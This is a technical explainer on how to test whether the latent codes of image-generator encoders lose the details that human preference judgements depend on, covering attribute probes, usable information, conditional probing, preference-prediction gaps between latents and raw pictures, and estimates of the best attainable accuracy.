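# How to test whether a learned latent representation has lost what people's preferences depend on

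## What it means for a latent to lose preference-relevant information

Most models that generate images, video or sound today work on a latent, a smaller code that a neural network called the encoder computes from the raw pixels or waveform. Reward models, which score an output by how likely people are to prefer it, usually take the finished picture as input, but some recent ones take the latent instead, which saves time and memory. However, the encoder makes the latent small by leaving out information. If it leaves out a detail that determines which of two pictures people prefer, a reward model that receives only the latent can predict their choice only by luck.

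Two concert posters generated from the same prompt might be identical except for the ticket conditions in small print along the bottom edge, which are legible on one and garbled on the other. Most people who look closely will prefer the legible poster. A reward model can do the same only if the encoder preserved the difference between the two strips of text, whose characters are a few pixels high.

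### From original to latent and back

A second network, the decoder, turns a latent back into a picture. Encoding a picture and then decoding its latent gives a reconstruction. Sander Dieleman's *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) describes the usual recipe. Developers train the encoder and decoder together until reconstructions are close to the originals, then freeze the encoder and train a generator on its latents. They usually measure closeness by combining a pixel-by-pixel error, a perceptual error based on the features of another pretrained network, and an adversarial term that penalises reconstructions a further network can tell from real pictures. This training doesn't use human preferences between outputs, so if the latent keeps a detail that people care about, that is because the detail also helped reconstruction.

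Image generators commonly use a variational autoencoder (VAE) as their encoder-decoder pair. Its latent is a grid of cells, each holding a short list of continuous numbers, one per channel. A discrete tokenizer starts from a similar grid, but the classic design replaces each list with the closest entry in a fixed codebook and keeps only that entry's index. Two image patches that map to the same entry are identical in the latent, however different they looked.

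### The arithmetic of compression

A colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels has 1024 × 1024 × 3 = 3,145,728 values. The latent has one cell for each f × f block of pixels, where f is the downsampling factor. At f = 8, long the standard choice, that makes a grid of 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. With C channels per cell, an image of height H and width W becomes C·H·W/f² numbers.

*oboro* (2025) reports that the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use 4 channels, so their latent for this image has 65,536 numbers, 48 times fewer than the image itself. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use 16 channels, which gives 262,144 numbers, 12 times fewer than the image. Latents have kept growing. Black Forest Labs, the company that develops FLUX, says the latent of FLUX.2 is eight times the size of Stable Diffusion's, which would be about 524,000 numbers for this image.

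The downsampling factor alone is a poor guide to a latent's capacity. *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (Zhang, Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) raises the factor to 16 and 32 to reduce the compute needed to train the generator, and adds channels to make up for the coarser grid. Its latent with factor 16 and 64 channels has 262,144 numbers, as many as one with factor 8 and 16 channels.

A latent's size also depends on how many bits each number takes. The 4-channel latent has 48 times fewer numbers than the image, but a pixel value normally takes 8 bits and a latent number 16 or 32, so at 16 bits the latent is only 24 times smaller than the uncompressed image. In pure mathematics, the count of numbers would not matter, since a single real number can hold unlimited information. Dieleman gives three practical reasons why it does matter: computers store numbers with finite precision, many encoders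 add noise, and neural networks are bad at learning the very intricate functions that would pack a lot of information into a few numbers. He thinks the last is the tightest limit. A discrete tokenizer has an explicit limit on how much information it can keep. At factor 16, with a codebook of 16,384 entries, the same image becomes 4,096 indices of 14 bits each, or about 7 kilobytes instead of 3 megabytes.

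*TokBench* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a reconstruction benchmark, takes 5 × 5 pixels as the minimum size for a clear character. At factor 8, such a character is smaller than one latent cell. A 4-channel VAE represents the cell's 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 pixel values with four numbers, which have to describe the character, part of its neighbour and the background behind both. Neighbouring cells can also carry information about the character, because, as *Your Latent Mask is Wrong* (2025) explains, the encoder computes each cell from a receptive field centred on its patch, and in a deep convolutional network that field extends beyond the patch. Still, training puts little pressure on the model to preserve strokes. Zhang and colleagues point out that reconstructing "orange" as "orango" lowers the peak signal-to-noise ratio, the standard measure of pixel error, by less than 0.5 decibels. A loss is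 therefore plausible, but a test is needed to find out whether it has happened.

### Choices between pairs, and a model of them

Most preference data for images consists of a prompt, two pictures, and a record of which one a person chose. The first version of Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of this kind, has 511,840 pairs with a winner and 71,907 ties, according to *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025).

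The usual way to turn such records into a reward model is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every output a a score r(a) and sets

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When two options have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to about 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The noise-aware latent reward model and *DiT-Reward* (2026) both learn this way from latents. Both freeze the VAE and train the layers above it, so preference training never changes which details the encoder keeps.

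If the encoder maps both posters to the same latent, the difference in r between them is zero, so the predicted probability is one half for any r. Real latents will rarely coincide exactly, but if the small differences between them are unrelated to which print is legible, the best prediction over many such pairs is still one half.

### When information counts as lost

Write a and b for the two originals, z(a) and z(b) for their latents, and Y for the human choice. The encoder has lost preference-relevant information if, for someone who already has both latents and the prompt, access to the originals would still improve the best possible prediction of Y. In the notation of information theory,

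I(Y; a, b | z(a), z(b), prompt) > 0.

"Best possible" means the prediction an ideal observer with unlimited data and computing power would make, not that of any existing reward model. The definition also doesn't require people's choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model, which cannot represent a group in which majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

We can measure this loss for the posters. Suppose 90 out of 100 people choose the legible poster, and it appears on the left half of the time. Given the original posters, the remaining uncertainty about a choice is 0.47 bits. Given latents that contain no information about legibility, it is 1 bit, so the encoder has lost 0.53 bits per pair.

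Most of what an encoder discards doesn't affect people's preferences. In Dieleman's example, a photograph of a dog in a field can be reconstructed with different blades of grass and nobody will notice, but an error of similar size in the dog's eyes stands out at once. A latent is meant to discard detail like the grass. Whether it has lost preference-relevant information always depends on which pairs are compared and who judges them. An encoder that ruins small print may lose nothing relevant on pairs of landscapes, or even on pairs of posters if the raters only glance at thumbnails.

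A loss can also leave pairwise accuracy (the share of pairs in which a predictor scores the preferred output higher) unchanged. Suppose two equally large groups of picture pairs cannot be distinguished by their latents, but 90% of people choose the left picture in one group and 60% do in the other. The best prediction from the latents is that 75% of people will choose the left picture in every pair. This gives the same winner for each pair as the best prediction from the original pictures, but it loses the difference in preference strength between the two groups.

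The encoder matters so much because of the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. A score computed from latents therefore carries no more information about the human choice than the latents do, and the latents carry no more than the originals. Once two different posters have the same latent, every later computation starts from the same input for both, so no extra layers, preference data or sharpening can separate them again. The inequality also applies to steps after the encoder. For example, the noise-aware latent reward model deliberately adds noise to its latents to match the half-finished pictures inside a generator, and its developers note that a winner's advantage in detail may fade under heavy noise even where the clean latent had it.

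The theorem applies only to reward models that depend on the latent alone, not to those that also receive the pixels. A less obvious exception is a reward model that scores the latent from which a poster was generated. The decoder computes the picture from that latent, so unless the decoder adds randomness of its own, the latent contains every detail that people can see in the picture. *DiT-Reward* proposes to score a generator's own latents when the generator and reward model share a latent space. The encoder can still lose information during training, when it compresses the finished pictures in the preference pairs. If small print vanishes at that step, the reward model never learns to score it, and will probably ignore it later even where the latent does contain it.

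### Three conditions that look alike from outside

Neither a reward model scoring the two posters equally nor a smear along the bottom edge of the decoded legible poster proves that the latent has lost preference-relevant information. People also make the opposite mistake, and *oboro* notes that they often blame the generator for illegible text and blurry faces when the VAE may be the cause.

**The information is absent from the latent.** This is loss as defined above. Only a different encoder can preserve the strokes, and switching takes a lot of work because a generator trained on the old latents has to be retrained on the new ones.

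**The information is present, but the predictor cannot extract it.** In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues introduced the idea of usable information, which is what a given class of predictors can learn from a representation. They illustrate it with intercepted encrypted messages, which are full of information about the opponent's plans but useless to a reader who cannot decrypt them. Similarly, a latent may hold preference-relevant details such as small print in a form too complex for a reward model that is small or has too little training data. A better predictor can extract them without violating the data processing inequality because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) notes, processing can make existing information easier to use but cannot create more.

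**The information is present, but the decoder does not render it.** The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes an image generator whose developers froze the encoder of an existing VAE and trained only the image decoder further, on text-rich pictures. According to the report, this was enough to improve small text. *Muse* (2023) enlarged the decoder of a discrete tokenizer, left the encoder and codebook unchanged, and got sharper detail in a picture of a shop front. The latents stayed the same in both cases, so they probably already contained some of the missing detail.

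A sharp reconstruction is evidence that the latent kept the print only if the letters match the original's, because a decoder can also invent details. *Sample what you can’t compress* (2024) describes a decoder that deliberately samples details the latent does not encode. Given a faint grey strip where the ticket conditions used to be, such a decoder might produce crisp letters that spell something else. If it did so for both posters, the reconstructions would look better even though the difference that decided people's choice was gone.

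The conditions can occur together, and each of the four available tests covers only part of the chain, so a failure on any one test has two possible explanations.

| Test | What it takes as input | Conditions it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Probing latents for attributes that people judge | Latents, with a label for each original (for example, whether its small print is legible) | Absent, or present but not extractable by the probe |
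| Comparing preference prediction from latents and from raw inputs | Pairs with human choices, once as latents and once as raw inputs | Absent, or present but not extractable by the predictor |
| Asking raters to tell originals from reconstructions | Originals and reconstructions, with people as judges | Absent, or present but not rendered |
| Measuring reconstruction of small text and faces | Originals and reconstructions, with recognition software as judge | Absent, or present but not rendered |

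## Probing latents for attributes that people judge

A probe is a small predictor trained on a frozen representation to test whether some attribute can be predicted from it. For the two concert posters, the attribute would be whether the ticket conditions are legible. If a probe that receives only latents can distinguish legible posters from garbled ones, the encoder has kept at least some of the detail that decides people's choice. Probing also shows which detail is at risk, which a single score for preference prediction can't do. For example, probes may predict colour harmony well from a latent but legibility poorly.

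### Ratings, probe and comparisons

The first step is to choose attributes and have people rate them. For generated pictures, obvious candidates are sharpness, colour harmony, legibility of text and whether hands look natural. Several raters should judge each original at the size people saw when they gave their preferences, because a flaw that shows only at four times that size probably didn't influence anyone's choice.

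The next step is to encode every original and train the probe on the resulting latents, keeping the encoder's weights fixed. If training also changed the encoder, the test would measure what a different encoder might keep. The test pictures should come from prompts that are not in the training set. Otherwise the probe can learn that posters for one festival are usually legible, and score well by detecting the festival rather than legibility.

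The probe's accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. If 80% of the posters are legible, a probe that ignores its input and always answers "legible" is right 80% of the time. Researchers avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of legible and garbled posters, or by reporting the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen legible poster above a randomly chosen garbled one. It is 0.5 for a probe that guesses at random and 1 for one that separates the two groups perfectly, whatever the share of legible posters.

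Disagreement between raters limits how well any predictor can match their answers. Suppose 90% of raters give one answer for every poster and 10% give the other. Two raters then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that always gives the majority's answer agrees with a single rater 90% of the time. The right ceiling is therefore how often one rater agrees with the majority of the others, because agreement between pairs of raters is lower than what a predictor can achieve.

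The most important comparison is with a predictor of the same label from the raw pixels. If that predictor also fails, the labels may be too few or too noisy, and the probe's failure is not evidence against the encoder. The predictor has to be strong, usually a pretrained vision network, because individual pixel values are almost useless to a linear classifier. It also needs the image at full resolution. Shrinking a 1024-pixel poster to 224 pixels, a common input size for vision networks, reduces a character five pixels high to about one pixel.

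### Usable information

Accuracy ignores how confident a probe is, and accuracies don't add or subtract in a meaningful way. Usable information does better on both counts. Fix a class of predictors V, for example all linear classifiers. Each predictor f in V takes a latent Z and assigns a probability to every possible label Y. The uncertainty that remains about the label is

H_V(Y given Z) = the lowest average value of −log₂ f[Z](Y) that any f in V can reach.

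H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no input. The usable information is the difference between them:

I_V(Z to Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y given Z).

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* requires V to include predictors that ignore their input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. Estimates of it can still be negative. On a balanced yes-or-no label, a probe that is always 99% confident but right only 70% of the time has an average loss of about 2 bits, while giving each answer 50% has a loss of 1 bit. A negative estimate is therefore a sign that the probe has overfitted, since the latent cannot be worse than no input.

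Ratings on a scale fit the same framework. If V consists of linear predictors that output a bell curve of fixed width, the usable information equals the variance of the ratings multiplied by R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains. The R² of a linear probe for sharpness is therefore the usable information about sharpness divided by the variance of the sharpness ratings.

Unlike Shannon information, usable information can increase through computation, and this is the difference that matters most here. By the data processing inequality, preprocessing can't help an ideal predictor, but it can help a linear classifier, which can't do the same computation itself. For example, decrypting an intercepted message adds no Shannon information but lets a simple predictor use the message. A good feature extractor does something similar by making the information in pixels easier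 for a simple predictor to use.

An encoder can destroy Shannon information and increase usable information at the same time. A linear probe might predict legibility better from latents than from pixels even if the encoder has blurred half of the small print beyond recovery. This is another reason to compare the probe on latents with a strong predictor on the raw input, rather than with a linear probe on pixels.

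Usable information can be estimated, unlike Shannon information in thousands of dimensions. The same work on computational constraints proves a bound on the estimation error, with one term that grows with the complexity of V and another that depends only on the number of samples. But this bound is loose. With 10,000 labelled pictures and probabilities between 1% and 99%, the second term alone is about a third of a bit at 90% confidence. In practice, it makes more sense to score the probe on held-out pictures and resample them to get an error bar.

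### Using the latent as a baseline

A natural way to look for a loss is to train one probe on features of the originals and another on the latents, then compare their performance. This comparison can miss a loss if the features and the latents capture different parts of the attribute. Suppose raters call a poster "cleanly printed" only if its colour gradients are smooth and its small print is legible. The latents might capture only the smoothness of the gradients, and features from a text-recognition network only the legibility of the print. The two probes could then score equally well, although the latents contain nothing about the print.

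Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a fix for a similar problem in language research. They wanted to know what the deeper layers of a language model contribute to predicting, say, a word's part of speech, beyond what the identity of the word already gives away. Their method trains one probe on the baseline B joined to the representation phi(X), and another on B joined to a vector of zeros. The result is

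Perf([B; phi(X)]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is the performance on held-out data. The zeros only keep the input the same size, and any constant would do. If Perf is the negative of the average log loss, the difference estimates conditional usable information, H_V(Y given B) − H_V(Y given B and phi(X)).

The choice of method can change the conclusion. With plain subtraction, the first contextual layer of the language model ELMo had 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word embeddings and the second had 0.16, an apparent loss of a fifth. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. In a larger model, RoBERTa, only the information that the word embeddings already supplied decayed in later layers, while the rest lasted much deeper into the network.

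To test an encoder, let B be the latent and phi(X) the features of the original. A positive difference then measures what those features add, and therefore what the latent does not make available to this class of probes. Hewitt and colleagues did not test this use of conditional probing. They built the method to credit a representation for what it adds to a baseline. Here the latent is the baseline, so a large difference counts against it.

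In an invented example, half of the posters in a set are legible, so H_V(Y) = 1 bit. A linear probe on the latent joined to zeros is right 70% of the time, with a stated confidence of 70%. Its average loss is 0.88 bits, so the latent has 0.12 bits of usable information about legibility. When features from a text-recognition network replace the zeros, the probe is right 95% of the time, with 95% confidence, and its loss falls to 0.29 bits. The features therefore add 0.59 bits of usable information per poster.

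The encoder may have destroyed less than 0.59 bits, because the text-recognition network may have extracted some information that the latents contain in a form the linear probe couldn't use. Suppose a small neural network replaces the linear probe and reaches 85% on the latents alone, while the probe with the added features stays at 95%. The loss on the latents is now 0.61 bits and the difference shrinks to 0.32 bits, so nearly half of the apparent information loss was due to the weakness of the linear probe. A better probe may reduce the remaining 0.32 bits further, or the encoder may have destroyed that information.

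A difference near zero is informative only if a probe on phi(X) alone predicts the label well. If phi(X) comes from a network that cannot resolve small print, the difference will be close to zero however much the encoder has lost.

### Checks on the probe itself

A FLUX-sized latent for a 1024×1024 image has 262,144 numbers. A linear classifier with that many inputs can fit almost any set of labels for 5,000 posters perfectly, including random ones. Regularisation and held-out data mostly solve this problem, but researchers have developed further checks, mainly for language models.

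**Control tasks with random labels.** In language research, a control task gives every word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on it only by memorising words, so if it does nearly as well on the control as on the real task, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about the representation. The design needs adapting for pictures, because if each picture gets its own random label, test accuracy will be at chance by construction, and only training accuracy will show how much the probe can memorise. A more useful version would give each prompt one random label and test on new pictures from the same prompts. If the probe succeeds, it can identify prompts from the latents, and its accuracy on legibility may partly reflect which prompts tend to produce legible text.

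**Probes of increasing capacity.** Hewitt and colleagues describe an unresolved disagreement over whether to use simple probes, complex ones, or a range. Simple probes are suited to testing whether a network represents something explicitly. To detect that information has been lost, though, we want to rule out that it is present in any form, so the strongest probe matters most. With enough training data, a larger class of predictors can only lower the best achievable prediction loss. It therefore makes sense to start with a linear probe, then try small and larger networks until performance stops improving. If performance is still improving at the largest probe, it is too early to conclude that the information is lost.

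**Description-length probes.** Probes on two latents can reach the same final accuracy but need different amounts of data to do so. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) proposed measuring the number of bits needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. One way to compute this is to train the probe on a first batch of labels, add up its log loss on the next batch, retrain on both, and so on. Suppose there are 10,000 balanced labels, and probes on both latents end at 90% accuracy with matching confidence. The probe on the first latent reaches 90% after 200 labels, while the probe on the second stays at chance until it has seen 8,000. The totals are about 4,800 and 8,900 bits. Usable information would be the same for both latents because it is defined using the best predictor in the class, and as Hewitt and colleagues point out, it does not measure how efficiently a predictor learns. The second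 latent is worse for a reward model, which must learn from a limited number of human choices.

**Spatial probes.** Many probing studies first average the representation over all positions, which gives a short vector and an easy regression but can make the probe miss small details. In a grid of 128 × 128 cells, a garbled word that covers five cells changes the average by only 0.03% of the change in each cell, and the probe has to detect that shift among all the other differences between posters. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel. A probe that keeps positions separate avoids these problems. It could score small windows of cells and keep the most extreme score, learn which positions to weight, or receive only the cells around the small print, with a margin because information about a character can end up in neighbouring cells. None of the studies below compares averaged probes with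 spatial ones, so they don't show how much the choice matters for attributes like legibility.

### Face attributes

Most of the published evidence on image latents comes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes. The majority are visible traits of the person, such as eyeglasses, a hat or brown hair, and a rater choosing between two generated portraits may not care about them. "Attractive" is a human judgement, but of the person rather than the picture's quality. "Blurry" is the closest to what preference raters judge.

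An early example is *Diffusion Autoencoders* by Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021). Their encoder compresses a portrait into a vector of 512 numbers, and their decoder is a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise step by step. Linear classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.925 over the 40 attributes on these vectors, compared with 0.891 on equally long vectors from StyleGAN. StyleGAN is an older generator that requires a search for the vector that best reproduces a given portrait.

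The same experiment shows that a high score on the 40 attributes guarantees little, because the vector can still lack details that nobody labelled. The 512-number vector is only part of the code. The rest is a noise map as large as the image, which holds what the vector leaves out. When Preechakul and colleagues kept the vector and replaced the noise map with random noise, the decoder still produced the same person, but with different details of hair and skin, and sometimes of the eyes or mouth. On SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which 1 means identical, reconstructions scored 0.991 with both parts and 0.677 with the vector alone.

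*Revisiting Diffusion Autoencoder Training for Image Reconstruction Quality* (Khungurn, Seripanitkarn and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same design, changed only how the autoencoder is trained. In the first phase, the decoder gets pure noise, so all its information about the picture has to come from the code. The second phase trains it mostly at low noise levels, where it learns fine detail. On CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels, this raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio of reconstructions from 24.0 to 26.1 decibels and gave the best results on SSIM and a perceptual measure. But linear probes did slightly worse on the new codes than on codes from the original training method.

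| Attribute | What the label records | AUROC, original training | AUROC, two-phase training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | Visible trait | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Wearing earrings | Visible trait, small | 0.901 | 0.882 |
| Brown hair | Visible trait | 0.857 | 0.822 |
| Straight hair | Visible trait | 0.797 | 0.764 |
| Attractive | Judgement of the person | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| Blurry | Close to picture quality | 0.966 | 0.966 |
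| Mean of all 40 | | 0.926 | 0.920 |

Khungurn and colleagues reasonably conclude from the small drop in the mean score that the new codes retain much of the information, but some individual scores changed more. The score for brown hair fell about five times as much as the average. The codes that allowed the most faithful reconstructions, and so presumably contained the most information about the pictures, gave the worst results with linear probes. Either the information about hair became harder to extract linearly, or the encoder discarded it to keep other details that help reconstruction more. Testing larger probes might have distinguished between these explanations. The paper also gives no figure for rater agreement, so the low score for straight hair could reflect unclear labels as much as a poor code.

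*All Roads Lead to Rome?* by Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) covers more kinds of latent. They trained linear probes for the 40 attributes on the latents of four models of 64 × 64 CelebA portraits: a VAE with 512 latent numbers, a VQ-VAE (a discrete tokenizer) with 768, a normalizing flow with 12,288, and a diffusion model, with a heavily noised version of the image as the latent. They trained each probe on equal numbers of portraits with and without the attribute and tested it on 100 of each, so chance was 50%. With 200 test portraits, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points.

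Probes for "Male" and "Heavy Makeup" reached 80% on the VAE, the VQ-VAE and the flow, but probes on the noised images did poorly. The VAE result is striking because Badrinath and colleagues report that its encoder loses so much that reconstructions are visibly poor even with its own decoder. The encoder still preserved these broad traits, which affect large parts of a face, though it did badly at nearly everything else.

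A normalizing flow transforms the image through invertible steps, so its latent has as many numbers as the image (64 × 64 × 3) and loses no information apart from rounding errors. Any gap between the linear probe on the flow's latents and the best predictor on the original portraits must therefore come from the probe or its training data. If the same probe had done badly on a compressed latent, the result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the encoder had lost information.

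### Aesthetic attributes

Work with labels closer to preference comes from Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* They probed vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and produce text, and not the compressed latents of image generators. Their results are therefore evidence about how well attribute probing works, and much weaker evidence about what a VAE loses. (Other researchers have trained probes for reward itself on successive layers of diffusion transformers, the networks inside many image generators.)

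Their main dataset, AADB, has human ratings of photographs on 11 aesthetic attributes and an overall score. For each layer, they averaged the representation over positions and fitted a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings, which is 1 if the two orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The best layer of the smallest model, Qwen3-VL 2B, reached 0.73 for the overall score, 0.72 for emphasis on an object, 0.69 for vivid colour and 0.52 for colour harmony, but only 0.29 for the rule of thirds and 0.17 for motion blur. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates these numbers slightly.

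More than half of the photographs share the same motion-blur rating, which leaves little variation to predict, so the low figure for motion blur does not show that the model fails to represent it. Ryu and Yanaka warn against comparing attributes by their correlations alone. The comparison with raw inputs would help, but with these labels, motion blur would be hard to predict from any input.

High correlations can also mislead. On a second dataset, PARA, probes on Qwen3-VL 4B reached correlations between 0.87 and 0.91 for every attribute, from colour to composition. But the PARA ratings correlate strongly with each other. More than 20 people rated each picture, all attributes appeared in one interface, and raters who liked a picture probably rated it highly on every attribute. Six successful probes on such labels may therefore all be detecting overall picture quality. Ryu and Yanaka used AADB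 as their main dataset for this reason.

AADB attributes also correlate with one another, though less, so a further check repeated the probing on Qwen3-VL 2B with altered photographs. Converting the photographs to greyscale removes colour and leaves shapes intact, while warping them distorts shapes and leaves colours roughly as they were. The probe for vivid colour did much worse on the greyscale photographs, while the probe for object emphasis hardly changed. Warping had the opposite effect. If both probes had relied on a single cue, such as general picture quality, each change should have affected them both in the same way. The check separates these two attributes convincingly, but it can't separate attributes that both depend on colour, such as vivid colour and colour harmony. A similar check for legibility would need a change that damages only the letters.

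Ryu and Yanaka also tested whether their list of attributes covers what people like, which matters for using probes to find preference-relevant losses. For each of 200 people, they trained a linear predictor of that person's ratings on 100 pictures and tested it on 50 others. One version received the full representation, and another received only the 11 attribute scores predicted from it. With Qwen3-VL 2B, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual ratings of photographs was 0.604 for the full representation and 0.585 for the 11 scores, so the list covered nearly everything that the predictor could use. For artworks, using the 11 scores instead of the full representation lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.480. The correlation also fell for the 50 photograph raters whose taste differed most from the average, for example from 0.463 to 0.436 with the smaller Gemma 3 model.

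An encoder could pass a probe for every attribute on a sensible list and still lose something that matters to people with unusual taste or, when the pictures are paintings, to everyone. Adding attributes to the list helps only if someone thinks to include what the encoder lost.

### Two ways to misread a probe

A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent. A linear probe can fail on the latents of an invertible flow, which retain all the information in the input, and a probe on averaged latents can fail because the averaging removed the detail. If a strong predictor succeeds on the raw input, a series of larger spatial probes all fail on the latents, and more training data doesn't help, loss becomes the most plausible explanation, though this is still an inference from failures. Discrete tokenizers allow a direct test without a probe. If a legible and a garbled version of the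 same poster produce identical tokens, the tokens have lost the difference between them.

The second mistake is to take a successful probe as proof that the latent kept the attribute. Generators that garble small print often garble headlines too, and headline letters are large enough for almost any encoder to preserve. A probe trained on ordinary generated posters may therefore learn to recognise garbled headlines and predict from them that the small print is garbled as well. It could reach 90% accuracy even if the latents kept nothing of the small print.

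Edited pairs would expose this, just as greyscale and warping separated colour from shape. Each pair would contain a legible poster and a copy with only the ticket conditions replaced by meaningless strokes of the same size and colour. If the existing probe's accuracy across both versions falls to chance, it was relying on the headline. A reward model trained on the same latents would probably learn the same shortcut. It would then fail on pairs where small print decides the choice, such as the two concert posters, which have identical headlines.

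## How to compare preference prediction from latents with prediction from raw inputs

A probe can detect the loss of an attribute only if someone thought to label it. Predicting preferences directly avoids this limit because the labels are people's choices, whichever details those choices depended on. With the two concert posters, nobody has to guess in advance that the ticket conditions matter.

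Researchers encode every picture in a preference dataset with the frozen encoder. They train one predictor on the latents and another on the raw pictures, using the same pairs and recorded choices. Then they test both on pairs whose prompts don't appear in the training set. The preference-prediction gap is the raw-picture predictor's pairwise accuracy minus the latent predictor's. If the raw-picture predictor is right on 74% of the test pairs and the latent predictor is right on 71%, the gap is 3 percentage points.

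With ideal predictors, the loss from latents could never be lower than the loss from raw inputs, because a predictor given the raw picture could run the encoder itself. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) studies the general form of this difference, the lowest achievable loss from processed data minus the lowest achievable loss from the original data. With real predictors, the latent predictor may have the lower loss, because encoding can make information easier to use. In that case, the raw-input predictor has failed to use some information in the pixels, and the comparison can't rule out that the encoder lost information too.

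### The best attainable accuracy

Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the left picture of a pair. The best possible predictor always picks the more popular picture, so it is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Its accuracy is the mean of max(p, 1 − p) over all pairs. If 90% of people agree on half of the pairs and 60% agree on the other half, the best attainable accuracy is 75%, so a predictor with 73% accuracy on these pairs is close to the best possible.

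Without this ceiling, a gap of zero is hard to interpret. Suppose the ceiling is 85% and both predictors reach 70%. Neither predictor captures the remaining 15 points, and the encoder may have lost the details needed for some or all of them. If the latent predictor reaches 84% instead, the encoder can have lowered accuracy by at most one point, and this conclusion doesn't require a raw-input predictor.

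*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the accuracy ceiling without using a model or the pictures. If p is the probability that a person prefers the first picture in a pair, the lowest possible error is the mean of min(p, 1 − p), which can be estimated by averaging the smaller vote share in each pair. With exact values of p for 1,000 pairs, the paper's bound implies that the estimate is within about 2 percentage points of the true value at 95% confidence.

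In practice, p has to be estimated from a few votes per pair. With a single vote, the winner's share is always 100%, and so is the estimated ceiling. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that this method underestimates the error on average, so the estimated ceiling tends to be too high. With m votes per pair, the bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/m for pairs where opinion clearly favors one side, but they guarantee only a rate of 1/√m for pairs close to an even split.

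Splitting the raters gives an estimate of the ceiling that errs in the other direction. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) does this for emotion labels on text, so that chance patterns in one set of votes can't influence both the ceiling and the evaluation. For picture pairs, the majority choice of all raters but one could serve as the prediction for the last rater's vote. This estimate is too low on average because the majority choice in a small group sometimes differs from that of the wider population.

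If 70% of people agree on every pair, the true ceiling is 70%. With 4 raters per pair, the split gives 61% on average and the plain vote shares give 75%. With 16 raters, the figures are 68% and 70%. Reporting both as lower and upper estimates makes sense, particularly for datasets with few votes per pair. For example, *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes a dataset of 918,315 pairs with three raters each.

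The ceiling also depends on how the test label is defined. In the same example, the best predictor matches the majority of three votes 78% of the time and the majority of 15 votes 95% of the time. Inoshita therefore treats single votes and majority votes as separate protocols. *TIT-Score* (2025) uses a more elaborate rule, in which 15 raters each choose a picture or declare a tie, and 10 matching votes settle the label. If there are not 10 matching votes, at least 8 raters must have chosen a picture, and at least 75% of those must agree. The rate at which raters agree with each other is a different quantity from the ceiling, and Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* to argue against treating it as the limit for a model.

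Selecting pairs by agreement raises the highest accuracy a predictor can reach, but it can also remove the pairs that matter most for this comparison. *HPSv3* (2025), which introduces a reward model and its dataset, reports 9 to 19 raters per image and an agreement threshold of 0.9. If a dataset kept only pairs on which 90% of raters chose the same picture, it would drop most pairs in which 80% of people prefer the legible poster and the rest don't notice the print. An encoder could then lose small print with almost no drop in measured accuracy.

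The votes used for the ceiling must come from the same viewing conditions as the test labels. Ushio and colleagues describe a mismatch in CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 50 labels each. The raters saw downscaled pictures, whereas the original labels effectively describe the pictures before downscaling, so the estimated minimum error was higher than the error a real network had already achieved. Votes on poster thumbnails would similarly give too low a ceiling for choices that people made at full size.

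### Why log-loss belongs beside accuracy

Accuracy depends only on which picture a predictor ranks higher. Log-loss also depends on the predictor's confidence. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the picture the person chose.

In the earlier example, 90% and 60% pairs are equally common. If the latents preserve only which picture in each pair is the favourite, the best predictor that uses them gives every favourite a probability of 75%, and accuracy stays at 75%.

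The average remaining uncertainty about a choice is 0.720 bits with the originals (0.469 for a 90/10 choice and 0.971 for a 60/40 choice) and 0.811 bits with the merged latents. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) proves that the lowest achievable log-loss equals this uncertainty, so the increase of 0.091 bits per pair is the encoder's information loss as defined at the start. If the favourite is equally often on the left and on the right, the originals supply 0.280 bits about each choice and the latents supply 0.189, so the encoder has lost about a third of the information even though the accuracy gap is zero.

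The measured gap between prediction from latents and prediction from raw inputs depends on how we score predictions. *A Theory of Feature Learning* (2015) addresses this by taking the largest gap that any bounded scoring rule could produce. For preference data, using both accuracy and log-loss is a practical compromise, though log-loss has its own problems.

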